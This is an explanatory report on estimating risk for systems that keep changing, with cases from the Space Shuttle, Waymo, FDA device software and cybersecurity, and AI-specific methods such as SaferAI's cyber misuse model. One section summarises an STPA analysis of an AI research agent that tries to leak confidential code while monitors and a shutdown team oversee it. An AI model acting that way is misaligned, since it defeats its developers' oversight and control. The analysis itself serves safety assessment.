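Suppose an old filter missed 2 of 3,000 harmful requests and its replacement missed 1 of 200. If the assessor gives the old record full weight, the estimated miss rate is 3 in 3,200, or about 0.09%. If the old record gets a tenth of that weight, the estimate is 0.24%, and if it gets none, the estimate is 0.5%. The assessor's choice of weight alone can change the estimate by a factor of about five.

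The data cannot settle that choice when the new record is short. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) consider an important role for expert judgment inevitable in such assessments. Starting from a supposedly neutral belief does not avoid the problem, because different neutral starting points can give conflicting advice when nobody has seen a failure, according to *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. The paper also warns that a deliberately pessimistic starting point can backfire when people use the result in later calculations. It recommends being candid instead of conservative, by using all the available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty.

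Drug regulators face the same question. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), a summary of draft guidance, covers "borrowing" data from earlier trials. According to Ji's *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), the company running the trial has to justify its starting beliefs, especially when it borrows outside data. The company therefore proposes how much to discount the earlier data, and the regulator decides whether to accept the proposal. AI developers in Europe and California largely choose their own methods, so in practice they choose the discount too.

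The discount can also be adjusted as new results arrive. Cytel's *FDA’s Bayesian Guidance* explains that the draft also discusses dynamic methods, which can borrow less when new results conflict with old ones. These methods offer some protection against a bad guess, but only once a conflict appears. Suppose an update raises a filter's miss rate from 0.1% to 1%. The first 30 test requests would still have a 74% chance of revealing no misses, so a dynamic method would probably continue to give the old record too much weight.

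### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions, so the record counts either fully or not at all. Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, think critics could reasonably call this draconian. Small changes can ruin a system's reliability but rarely do, so the old record is still relevant, although it is hard to say how much less relevant it has become.

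Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, ask the assessor a different question: how confident are you that the new system is no worse than the old one? They then calculate the worst result that fits the answer. If the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90% confident that the new one is no worse, the other 10% has to allow for a system that always fails:

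0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.10

The expected failure rate is about 1 in 10, a hundred times the old rate, even though the assessor thinks the new system is probably at least as good. A little testing greatly lowers this estimate. In a similar example, where the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails no more than once in 1,000 demands, the worst-case estimate starts at 0.11. It falls to about 0.005 after ten tests without a failure, and to just over 0.001 after 1,000.

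It then stops falling, no matter how many more tests the new system passes. The assessor has said only that the old system is at least that good and that the new one is probably no worse, so in the worst case both are exactly that good. Littlewood and colleagues accept that this can be too conservative. An assessor who knows more about the old system, such as how likely it is to have no faults, can get a lower figure.

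They also found that assessors who are certain the new system is better are being optimistic if they start with the same beliefs they held about the old one, even though this seems cautious. In one example, after 100,000 tests without a failure, the worst case is an expected 2.6 failures per 100,000 demands, but reusing the old beliefs gives about 0.9. Those beliefs allow for the possibility that the new system is very bad, which failure-free tests soon rule out. But they give too little weight to the possibility that the redesign turned a very bad system into a mediocre one, which is harder to detect.

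An excellent record for the old system can even make the new one harder to approve. Salako and colleagues show that if the old system looks nearly perfect, a cautious assessor must seriously consider that the new one may be worse, and may need more tests of the new system to rule this out. They warn assessors against comparing several ways of stating their confidence and picking the most favorable result.

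These methods could help a developer that replaces an AI safeguard, because the developer usually has some reason to think the replacement is at least as good. They are much less useful for assessing misuse risk. An assessor who expects a new model to be better at finding software flaws already believes it is less safe, and needs to know how much more harm might follow.

### When every step gets easier

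Suppose an attacker has to complete five steps, such as finding a target, breaking in and avoiding detection. Each step succeeds 30% of the time, independently of the others. A new model then raises the chance to 60% for every step:

- Before: 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.0024, or about 1 attempt in 400
- After: 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078, or about 1 in 13

If an attack requires five independent steps, doubling each step's chance of success from 30% to 60% makes the whole attack 2⁵, or 32, times as likely to succeed, raising its chance from about 0.24% to 7.8%. If the steps always succeed or fail together, the attack is as likely to succeed as any one step. Its chance then only doubles, from 30% to 60%, but the starting estimate is more than 120 times higher than if the steps were independent.

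Real attacks fall somewhere in between, partly because people who are good at one step tend to be good at the others. Suppose a quarter of attackers are experts, who succeed at each of five steps 90% of the time, and the rest are novices, who succeed at each step 10% of the time. The average success rate per step is 30%. If a model raises the novices' rate to 50% and doesn't help the experts, the average rises to 60%. But the share of all attempts that succeed rises only from 14.8% to 17.1%, because experts already accounted for nearly all of the successes. An analyst who multiplied the averages would have predicted a 32-fold increase, and would also have missed that novices, who almost never succeeded before, now succeed about once in 32 attempts.

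Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume that their parameters are independent, although this assumption is rarely justified. A model with five steps has ten pairs of steps that could be related, and a model with ten steps has 45.

AI can also let more people attack and let each of them attack more often. Published models, including the one in Murray, Barrett and colleagues' *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), therefore estimate the number of attackers and attempts separately from the chance of success. Defenders, too, can use AI to repair flaws and detect intruders. The table adds both effects to the invented example.

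| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success at each step | Successful attacks a year, independent steps | Successful attacks a year, steps that succeed or fail together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before the new model** | 1,000 | 30% | 2.4 | 300 |
| **Attackers become more capable** | 1,000 | 60% | 78 | 600 |
| **They also attack more often** | 3,000 | 60% | 233 | 1,800 |
| **Defenders cancel the gain in skill** | 3,000 | 30% | 7.3 | 900 |
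| **Defenders improve further** | 3,000 | 20% | 1.0 | 600 |

In the last row, the defenders have made every step harder than it was before the new model. If the steps are independent, successful attacks fall by 60%, even though there are three times as many attempts. If the steps succeed or fail together, successful attacks double. An analyst who does not know how the steps are related therefore cannot tell whether the risk has gone up or down.

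One very strong barrier may be a better defense in that case. Suppose defenders leave the attackers' success rate at 60% on four steps but cut it to 0.6% on the fifth. Since an attack can't succeed more often than its hardest step, the expected number of successes in 3,000 attempts is at most 18, however the steps are related, and about 2.3 if they are independent. Both numbers are lower than before the change, although attackers may find a way around the fifth step.

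The multiplication also requires a meaningful starting estimate. If the old model succeeded at one step only once in 1,000 tries and the new one succeeds 30% of the time, that improvement alone makes the attack 300 times as likely. If nobody had ever completed the step, the old estimate would be zero, and no multiplier could correct it.

### How long a safety margin lasts

An assessor may instead ask how long it will take for the best models to reach a dangerous level. Suppose a capability doubles every d months and becomes dangerous at m times today's level. After t months it will have grown by a factor of 2 to the power t/d, which equals m when t is d × log₂(m). If the assessment takes r months, the time left when it ends is:

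time left = d × log₂(m) − r

A capability that becomes dangerous at four times its current level is two doublings away from danger. If it doubles every four months, it will reach that level in eight months, leaving five months after a three-month review. If it doubles every two months, it will reach that level in four months, leaving only one. Doubling the speed of growth therefore cuts the remaining time by 80%, because the review still takes three months. If the capability doubles every six weeks, no time remains after the review.

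Doubling the margin, to a danger level of eight times today's capability, adds only one more doubling, which takes two months in the faster case. Small measurement errors also matter. If the model's true capability was 1.5 times what testers managed to draw out, the slower case would have 2.7 months left instead of five. In the faster case, the capability would pass the danger level a few days before the review ended.

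Researchers have measured doubling times for some AI capabilities, but the formula is accurate only if the same pace continues. If AI speeds up AI research, each doubling may take less time than the one before. For example, if the first takes four months and the second takes two, the margin lasts six months, leaving three after the review. Progress could also slow down, and the formula would then give too early a date.

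Smooth growth is a particularly bad assumption when progress comes in jumps. Jackson and colleagues warn that improvements to a model's architecture can suddenly change the probabilities in a risk model. A developer may also use up the whole margin in a day by releasing a model four times as capable as the last one or by connecting an existing model to new tools.

Steady progress on the steps of a task can look like a jump on the whole task. Suppose a task has ten independent steps and a model completes each one 80% of the time. It will finish the whole task on about 11% of attempts. If its error rate at each step halves from 20% to 10%, and then to 5%, it will finish the task about 35% and then 60% of the time. An assessor who had measured only the whole task would have seen the success rate roughly triple after the first halving, but could not have used that growth rate to predict what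 came next, because another tripling would take the success rate above 100%.

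## How do other industries assess products that keep changing?

The Space Shuttle, self-driving cars, medical software and computer security are real cases in which people had to assess something that kept changing, whereas most of the numbers in the last section were invented. None of them is a general-purpose AI model, which helps separate the problems caused by change from the problems specific to AI. In each case, assessors relied on something that stayed the same while the product or its surroundings changed.

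### The Space Shuttle

The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011. Two flights killed their crews, Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports that working engineers at NASA put the chance of such a loss at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

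Flight records did not support the managers' figure. A range safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 24. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer rate for mature rockets, and that great care over parts and inspection might bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that the chance of success for a crewed vehicle was "necessarily very close to 1.0."

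In *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*, Jones traces this attitude to the Moon program. An analysis had put Apollo's chance of success below 5%, and NASA's administrator stopped such analyses because he feared the numbers would do irreparable harm. NASA later needed a risk study for the Shuttle because the Shuttle was due to launch a spacecraft carrying plutonium. The study found that solid-fuel boosters had failed about once in 40 launches, but NASA chose to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

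NASA also relaxed its definition of failure as the flights went on. Engineers had designed the rubber seals in the booster joints not to erode. When hot gas ate into one seal to a third of its radius, officials claimed a safety factor of three because a test seal had failed only when cut three times as deep. Feynman compared this to finding a crack a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge, which would mean the design had failed even though the bridge was still standing.

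He found the same pattern in the main engines. The original rule let a part run for only half as long as two sample parts had run without trouble. By 1986, NASA let some turbine blades run up to the shortest time after which engineers had found a crack, and it argued that a cracked blade had not failed unless it broke.

Feynman's estimate for the Space Shuttle's main engines shows how to use the record of a machine that engineers keep repairing. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, but only three of those failures came in the second half. Counting all 16 would have been unfair, since engineers had probably fixed many of the causes, but ignoring them would have been worse. Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds, equal to 500 flights, would bring at least one new surprise. That gave a failure probability of 1 in 500 per engine per flight, to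 which he added the risk from known but unsolved problems.

The Shuttle had flown too few times for its record to settle the dispute. Challenger was lost on the 25th Shuttle flight, and by the 3/n rule, 24 flights without a loss can rule out only risks above about 1 in 8 per flight. After the accident, NASA went back to PRA, and the table shows the results.

| Estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle on one flight |
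|---|---|
| **NASA managers before Challenger** | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Working engineers before Challenger** | About 1 in 100 |
| **Contractor's study just after Challenger** | 1 in 78 |
| **Limited PRA, 1998** | 1 in 234 |
| **Full PRA, 2006** | 1 in 67 |
| **Full PRA, 2009** | 1 in 85 |
| **Retrospective estimate for the first flight, 2011** | 1 in 12 |
| **Actual record, 1981–2011** | 2 in 135, or about 1 in 68 |

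The contractor's figure comes from the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, which also quotes a NASA official who remembered the old estimate as 1 in 10,000. That estimate of the risk would still have been far too low.

The estimate improved from 1 in 67 to 1 in 85 mainly because the model was updated to include safety changes NASA had made after Columbia. NASA had reduced the amount of insulating foam that broke off the fuel tank during launch, and had given crews ways to inspect and repair the heat shield in orbit or wait for rescue. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues explain in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview* that the 2006 model had not included these changes. Adding them cut the estimated risk from launch debris by about 70%. But new tests of how much damage the wing panels could take would have roughly doubled the estimated risk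 from small meteoroids and space junk if inspection and rescue had not offset the increase.

Hamlin and colleagues observe that their result agrees well with the record at the time, two losses in 129 flights. This is weak support, because that record is consistent with any constant risk from about 1 in 18 to 1 in 530, and the risk was not constant.

In 2011, NASA used the mature model to estimate how dangerous the Shuttle had been on earlier flights, before the fixes. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the risk for the first flight as 1 in 12. A news report on collectSPACE gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. At those odds, the chance of 24 safe flights before Challenger was about 7%. The early crews may have been lucky, or analysts who knew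 how both accidents had happened may have given those causes too much weight.

Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, found that the Shuttle's risk changed in steps, rather than falling smoothly as engineers often expect when a system matures. Risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with the main dangers. According to Benjamin and colleagues, it fell by about 40% with the redesign after Challenger. It then rose by about 80% in the late 1990s, when a federal directive led NASA to stop using Freon to apply the foam and more debris began to hit the orbiter. Dozens of safe flights with the old foam were poor evidence about the new foam, even though the Shuttle looked the same. After Columbia, risk fell by about 35%. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (2013), a later NASA paper with the same main title, adds that an engine upgrade unintentionally raised some risks.

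Benjamin and colleagues also estimated how much risk analysts miss in a new system. They calculate that just before Challenger's last flight, the real risk was about five times what a detailed PRA would have shown, because nobody yet appreciated the danger from the seals and the foam. The factor was about ten for the early Soviet Soyuz and Molniya rockets, which engineers rushed to develop, about three for the American Atlas, and close to one for the Delta. Delta's designers had started from an older rocket, Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches, and had replaced the parts that proved unreliable.

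In all these programs, the risk of losing a vehicle tended to halve about every 40 flights, because engineers fixed hidden problems as they were discovered. An AI developer may benefit in the same way if it keeps the same safeguards through several models, but less so if it replaces most of the system each time, since that is closer to starting with a new rocket.

NASA's analysts simplified their task by assuming a generic orbiter on a generic 11.4-day mission and leaving out the payload and any spacewalks. They also agreed on the outcome to estimate, the loss of the crew and vehicle. An AI developer could likewise define one outcome and one standard use. But it would be hard to justify leaving out what customers do with a general-purpose model, the equivalent of the payload, because much of the danger comes from those uses.

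### Self-driving cars

Driverless cars change more often than the Shuttle did, but they produce far more data. In 2016, before companies had much of it, *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock) calculated how many miles it would take to show that such cars were safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, running day and night at 25 miles an hour.

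Proving that the cars are safer than human drivers takes even longer. If their death rate really were 20% lower, a company would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years, for an 80% chance of showing it. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by driving them before release. They recommended simulations, pilot programs and regulations designed to change as evidence came in.

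UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, offers a way to assess a vehicle before it has a long driving record. The developer must write a safety case for the vehicle, have it independently assessed, and update it as the vehicle changes. The standard lists hazards and common oversights that the developer must address, but it sets no maximum crash rate and requires no road test.

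Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, also uses a safety case to judge whether its cars are ready, and later checks that judgment against crash statistics. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver. Compared with human drivers on similar streets, they had 82% fewer crashes that injured anyone and 95% fewer that caused a serious injury or death. The 95% figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their calculation requires a record with no deaths, and Waymo's comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries.

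Those miles also come from many versions of the software. Waymo (2026) had reported the same 82% reduction in injury crashes after more than 220 million miles, through the end of March. If the software introduced in April had doubled the rate of injury crashes, the cumulative reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79% by the end of June, because four-fifths of the miles were driven before April. Subtracting the earlier report's figures from the later one's suggests that injury crashes from April to June were roughly 80 to 85% below the human rate, so no such increase seems to have occurred.

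Assessors can detect a problem from the new miles sooner when the harm is more common. At Waymo's pace of about 4 million miles a week, its cars have around 11 injury crashes every four weeks. If an update doubled the rate, there would be about 21, and the company would probably notice within about a month. Crashes that cause serious injury or death happen only about once in five months, so a doubling could go unnoticed for years. For those crashes, assessors have to rely on the older miles, on milder crashes as a warning sign, and on the safety case.

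Independent evidence takes longer to arrive. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes that people would normally report to the police than human drivers had. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. This is good evidence for Waymo's general claim, but when it appeared in July 2026, the newest software in the study was at least 18 months old. The institute could not calculate a rate for other companies because they do not publish their driverless mileage. It also considers the federal reporting system too weak to monitor a large expansion continuously.

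Averages also apply only to the conditions in which they were measured. Waymo's comparison with human drivers covers surface streets but not freeways, and analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars stay on roads mapped in advance. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets.

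Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing collided, so the incident would not have affected its crash statistics even if they had included freeways. Several cars had made the same mistake in an unusual situation. A human driver who misreads a road closure is usually the only one to do so, but every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so many cars can make the same mistake at once. Nuclear analysts worry about this kind of failure, which they call common-cause failure. Because of it, a million miles of ordinary driving can provide very little evidence about a rare situation in which the whole fleet would fail together.

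Regulators and companies can still assess driverless cars because the cars always do the same job, in known places, and people already do that job at a measured rate of harm. An AI developer could assess a narrow product in the same way, for example by comparing the mistakes of an assistant that answers a bank's customers with those of human staff, but it could not do this for a whole general-purpose model. California could also withdraw permission to drive on freeways while still allowing the cars on streets. A developer can similarly switch off a tool or a product, but it cannot easily withdraw a skill that customers also use for legitimate work.

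### Medical software

In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally has to submit a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. This is a burden for companies that want to retrain software regularly on new patient data. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The company can then carry out the changes in the plan without applying again each time.

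In guidance from December 2024, the FDA asks for a plan with three parts. The first describes the planned changes, which should be specific enough to test. The second is a protocol for how the company will collect data, retrain the software, test it against criteria fixed in advance, release the update and inform users. The third assesses the benefits and risks of each change, including how several changes might affect one another.

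A 2019 FDA discussion paper describes software that monitors intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when one becomes unstable. The company plans to retrain it to give fewer false alarms without missing more real emergencies, and can release a new version if it meets the agreed criteria. If the retrained software can also predict instability 15 minutes ahead, the company cannot advertise this ability under the plan. It has to return to the FDA, even though the software has improved, because doctors would use a prediction differently from an alarm and nobody has assessed what happens when the prediction is wrong.

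A change also generally falls outside the plan if it gives the device a new medical purpose, such as use for another disease, or if the company departs from the agreed method. The company cannot release a version under the plan if it fails the tests.

Fixing the criteria before seeing the results helps prevent the gradual relaxation of standards that Feynman found at NASA, but poorly worded criteria can still let performance decline. Suppose a plan allowed each version's detection rate to be up to two percentage points lower than the previous version's. Software that began by detecting 90% of cases could detect only 80% after five updates that all passed. Comparing every version with the one the regulator originally approved avoids this. The company also needs fresh test data from time to time, because software that it has repeatedly adjusted against the same cases may do better on those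 than on others.

The intended use is the main thing that stays fixed, and a general-purpose AI developer doesn't have one. The developer could still write a good plan for parts of its system, such as a filter. The plan might allow weekly retraining on new attack methods, provided each version missed no more than 0.5% of harmful requests in a fresh test and did not block many more harmless ones. If a version failed, the developer would keep the old one.

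A plan for the next model would be much harder to write, because the developer does not know before training exactly what the model will be able to do. The developer could promise to release the model without a new review only if it scored below certain limits on dangerous tasks. But unlike the company with the intensive care software, the developer could not deal with an unexpected ability by choosing not to advertise it, because users would find it anyway.

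### Cybersecurity

A company's risk of being hacked can rise even when its computers haven't changed, because attackers have found a new method. Security specialists therefore separate the stable features of a flaw from those that can change.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) gives a known software flaw a severity score from 0 to 10. The base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over the internet, whether the attacker needs an account or help from a victim, and how much data or control a successful attack would give. A flaw that lets anyone on the internet take over a computer scores close to 10. The base score is designed to stay the same over time, but analysts can combine it with separate measures to get an adjusted score when, for example, someone publishes a working attack. Another system, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, estimates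 every day how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days.

A severity score does not tell a company how much money it might lose. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) is a method for estimating that, and Jackson and colleagues call it the most mature attempt to bring insurance-style calculation to cyber risk. The analyst estimates how often attackers will try, how likely each attempt is to succeed and how much a success would cost. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company expects 20 serious attempts a year, that 5% succeed and that each success costs $400,000:

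20 × 0.05 × $400,000 = $400,000 a year

In practice the analyst gives each factor a range instead of a single value, and a computer simulates thousands of possible years. The results would vary widely from year to year even with single values. The company expects an average of one successful attack a year, so if attacks are independent, it has a 37% chance of none in a given year and an 8% chance of three or more. The average alone would be a poor guide to how much insurance to buy.

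Suppose a new AI tool triples both the number of attempted attacks and the chance that each one succeeds. The expected loss rises ninefold, to $3.6 million, although the company has changed nothing. Jackson and colleagues point out that FAIR and similar frameworks assume human attackers whose characteristics are fairly stable. The frameworks cannot easily represent rapid growth in capability, or trace how a particular AI ability makes a particular attack possible. FAIR's formula still works, but the company would need new inputs almost as soon as it had finished estimating the old ones.

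Companies therefore depend less on the estimate than on repairing flaws quickly. When a software maker publishes a repair, or patch, attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. If they need 20 days to build an attack and a company installs the patch in 10, it is safe from that attack. If AI cuts their time to 2 days, the same company is exposed for 8. A company can measure its patching time reliably and knows that shortening it will help, even if it doesn't know how many attackers there are.

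Patching works well because an ordinary flaw is in a particular piece of code, in particular versions of a program. Once the maker corrects the code, every customer who installs the patch is protected, and the description of the flaw remains accurate for anyone who has not. AI developers can adopt the practice of fast repair, and Jackson and colleagues note that specialists have already produced a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. However, a trick for getting past a model's safeguards usually does not depend on a single faulty line of code. The developer can retrain the model or its filter to resist the trick, but a reworded version may still work.

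The severity score would also change. A trick that gets a model to help with hacking may do little harm if the model is weak, but it is much more serious if the model can break into a power company. The developer would have to score the trick again for each new model.

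## Can probabilistic risk analysis be adapted to frontier AI?

A formula like FAIR's still works when AI makes attackers more capable, but someone has to estimate the new inputs. Analysts of frontier AI have a harder job than a company's security team because they must also work out which harms to put in the formula. Since 2025, several research groups have tried to adapt probabilistic risk analysis (PRA) to this job.

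### Where the reactor method stops working

Each step of probabilistic risk analysis is harder to carry out for frontier AI than for a nuclear reactor. A nuclear analyst can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, divide the plant into parts that behave much the same from year to year, look up how often those parts fail, and correct for failures that share a cause.

Nobody has a complete list of the harms a general-purpose model might cause or help people cause, and a model has no separate parts that an analyst could assess one at a time. Further training or a new release can also change how it makes decisions. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) compares the task to modeling a control system that might rewrite its own logic while it runs.

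Failure data are scarce too. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) points out that some feared harms, such as losing control of an AI system, have no precedent. The incidents that have happened usually involved older models. Nuclear analysts can estimate the beta factor for shared causes from decades of records. An AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others, but analysts have no comparable record for measuring how strongly the steps are linked.

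### Searching by category and estimating in bands

Wisakanto and colleagues deal with the missing list by searching for dangers systematically, instead of starting from those people already talk about. The assessor works through four groups of "aspects" of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (what its tools and permissions let it do) and the parts of society it could affect. The assessor traces how each aspect could lead to harm, then works backward from possible harms to the conditions that would allow them.

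This lets a reader see which categories the assessor covered, though it cannot prove that the list is complete. It should also help the assessor see where to resume the search when something changes, such as when an existing model gains a new affordance by being connected to a company's payment system.

Wisakanto and colleagues think precise probabilities would be unjustified for events with no history, so their assessors choose bands that each span about a factor of ten. A workbook combines the results into a report card and keeps the evidence and assumptions behind each one. Murray and colleagues summarize the suggested formula for likelihood:

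P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Suppose an assessor puts the first term between 10% and 100%, and the other two between 1% and 10%. Multiplying them gives a risk between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. That range is narrow enough to distinguish the risk from one in a billion, but too wide to show whether a new model has doubled it. Steady growth could also go unnoticed, because each band spans a factor of ten. A risk that doubles with every release takes more than three releases to grow that much, so most releases would leave the report card unchanged.

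### Looking for unsafe interactions

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), whose handbook Nancy Leveson co-wrote, looks for both ordinary failures and dangers that arise even when every component works. The analyst first decides which losses are unacceptable and which system states could lead to them, then draws a diagram of who controls what, including people, teams and software. The analyst then asks how each instruction these controllers give could be unsafe and, finally, what might cause that.

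*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a published scenario in which an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might try to send confidential code to outsiders. Other AI models and human auditors check the agent's work, and a team of staff can shut the agent down.

For example, an analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the team never orders the agent to be shut down, gives the order when nothing is wrong, gives it at the wrong time, or keeps the agent shut down for too long or not long enough. If the team hesitates after the agent tries to leak code, the code may be out before they give the order. An engineer who only checked that the shutdown command worked would miss this danger.

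Mylius concludes that STPA can identify causes that less structured methods may miss, and suggests using it alongside capability thresholds and model tests. The trial is modest evidence for this because it started from a ready-made list of 18 hazards and followed one in detail. It shows how to find the causes of a known hazard, but not how to discover unknown hazards. STPA also doesn't estimate probabilities, although analysts could use its scenarios in a PRA.

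Its main attraction for a fast-changing technology is that much of the diagram can be reused when the model changes. If the same people and safeguards oversee the new agent, the analyst can keep the questions and recheck the answers. The first analysis may be slow, however. Mylius cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months and found defects. Catching these early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

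### From test scores to dollars

Murray and colleagues went further toward a conventional PRA. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose a set of scenarios that represents the main risks.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI.
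4. Choose something measurable that indicates how capable an AI model is, such as its score on a benchmark.
5. Ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score.
6. Combine the answers in a computer simulation.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and measured all the harm in dollars. The attacks ranged from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and included ransomware, data theft and sabotage of infrastructure.

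For ransomware attacks on small companies, they estimated that ten criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year without AI, that 6.4% succeed, and that each success costs the victim about $0.8 million:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

They checked this by calculating what the criminals would earn, which came to about $210,000 a year before costs for each member of a ten-person group. They thought this figure was plausible.

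AI capability was measured with two benchmarks, chosen from more than 20. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had paid rewards. In late 2025 the best agents solved 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Neither benchmark tests how well a model deceives people, so the experts had to infer that from performance on technical tasks.

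The experts based their estimates on what a model could do, so they did not need to know which model attackers would use. For example, they estimated how likely a criminal group would be to get into a company's network with the help of a model that could solve a particular challenge. When a new model comes out, an analyst can run the benchmarks and look up the matching estimate without consulting the experts again. This is probably the method's most useful feature for a technology that changes every few months. But once models can solve every task, the estimates don't cover further improvements, and they also go out of date when criminals or their targets change how they operate.

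The method also partly deals with linked steps. The experts estimated each step's chance of success assuming the attacker had completed the previous one. In the earlier example of expert and novice attackers, 30% complete the first step, but 70% of those complete the second, because most of them are experts. Multiplying these conditional probabilities gives the right answer even when the steps are related. The method doesn't cover links between the other factors, such as more criminals joining in when attacks become more profitable.

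As with FAIR, the simulation uses a range for each factor instead of a single value. With late-2025 AI, for instance, the most likely number of criminal groups was 12, but the range ran from about 4 to 58. Each group could make about 70 to 590 attempts a year, so the total could be fewer than 300 or more than 30,000. The table gives the results of 100,000 runs for ransomware attacks on small companies.

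| AI available to attackers | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Most likely | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Best models of late 2025** | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| **Models that solve every benchmark task** | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The high estimate for late-2025 AI is about 200 times the low one, and the ranges in the two rows largely overlap. The results suggest that more capable AI raises the risk, but give little indication of how much. The second row is probably the better guide to late-2026 models, though those models may have abilities that neither benchmark measures.

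With late-2025 AI, the estimated damage was higher than without AI in seven of the nine scenarios. It rose most for phishing by amateurs, and no single factor was behind the increases across scenarios. Damage fell for espionage by states and for ransomware attacks on large companies. One explanation was that AI tools might get in the way of skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also suspected a statistical side effect. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulation uses a distribution with this mean:

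mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the estimate without AI runs from 5 to 100 groups, with 10 the most likely number, which gives a mean of about 24. If the estimate with AI runs from 8 to 14, with 11 most likely, the mean is 11. The most likely number has gone up, but the mean has fallen by more than half because the second range leaves out the extreme cases.

The study also assumed that attackers could get past all of a model's safeguards and that defenders would not improve, which both raise the estimates. It left out entirely new kinds of attack, which lowers the total. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions and consider comparisons between risks more useful.

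### Human experts and simulated ones

All the figures in the table came from simulated experts. The researchers gave the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 descriptions of five imaginary cybersecurity specialists and asked it to answer as each of them. Human experts estimated only one of the nine scenarios, the ransomware attacks on small companies, and the table uses the simulated answers for that one too.

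SaferAI, the organization behind the project, turned to AI because human experts are scarce and slow. Of the 43 specialists it approached, nine took part. Each had to make 50 estimates, giving a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence, then discuss the results with the others and revise them. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI estimates that one scenario costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks. Doing all nine scenarios one after another would take more than 16 months.

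The human answers also had flaws. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the starting value, gave a figure for attackers with AI that was a third of the figure for attackers without it. Another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability. Some experts whose estimates were far from the group's average gave suitably wide ranges, but others were as confident as everyone else.

The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Because these quantities are multiplied together, two that are each 70% lower make the risk estimate only 9% as large. This helps explain why the human experts sometimes estimated an increase in risk more than ten times as high as the simulated experts did. The human experts could also be wrong, since nobody knows the true figure.

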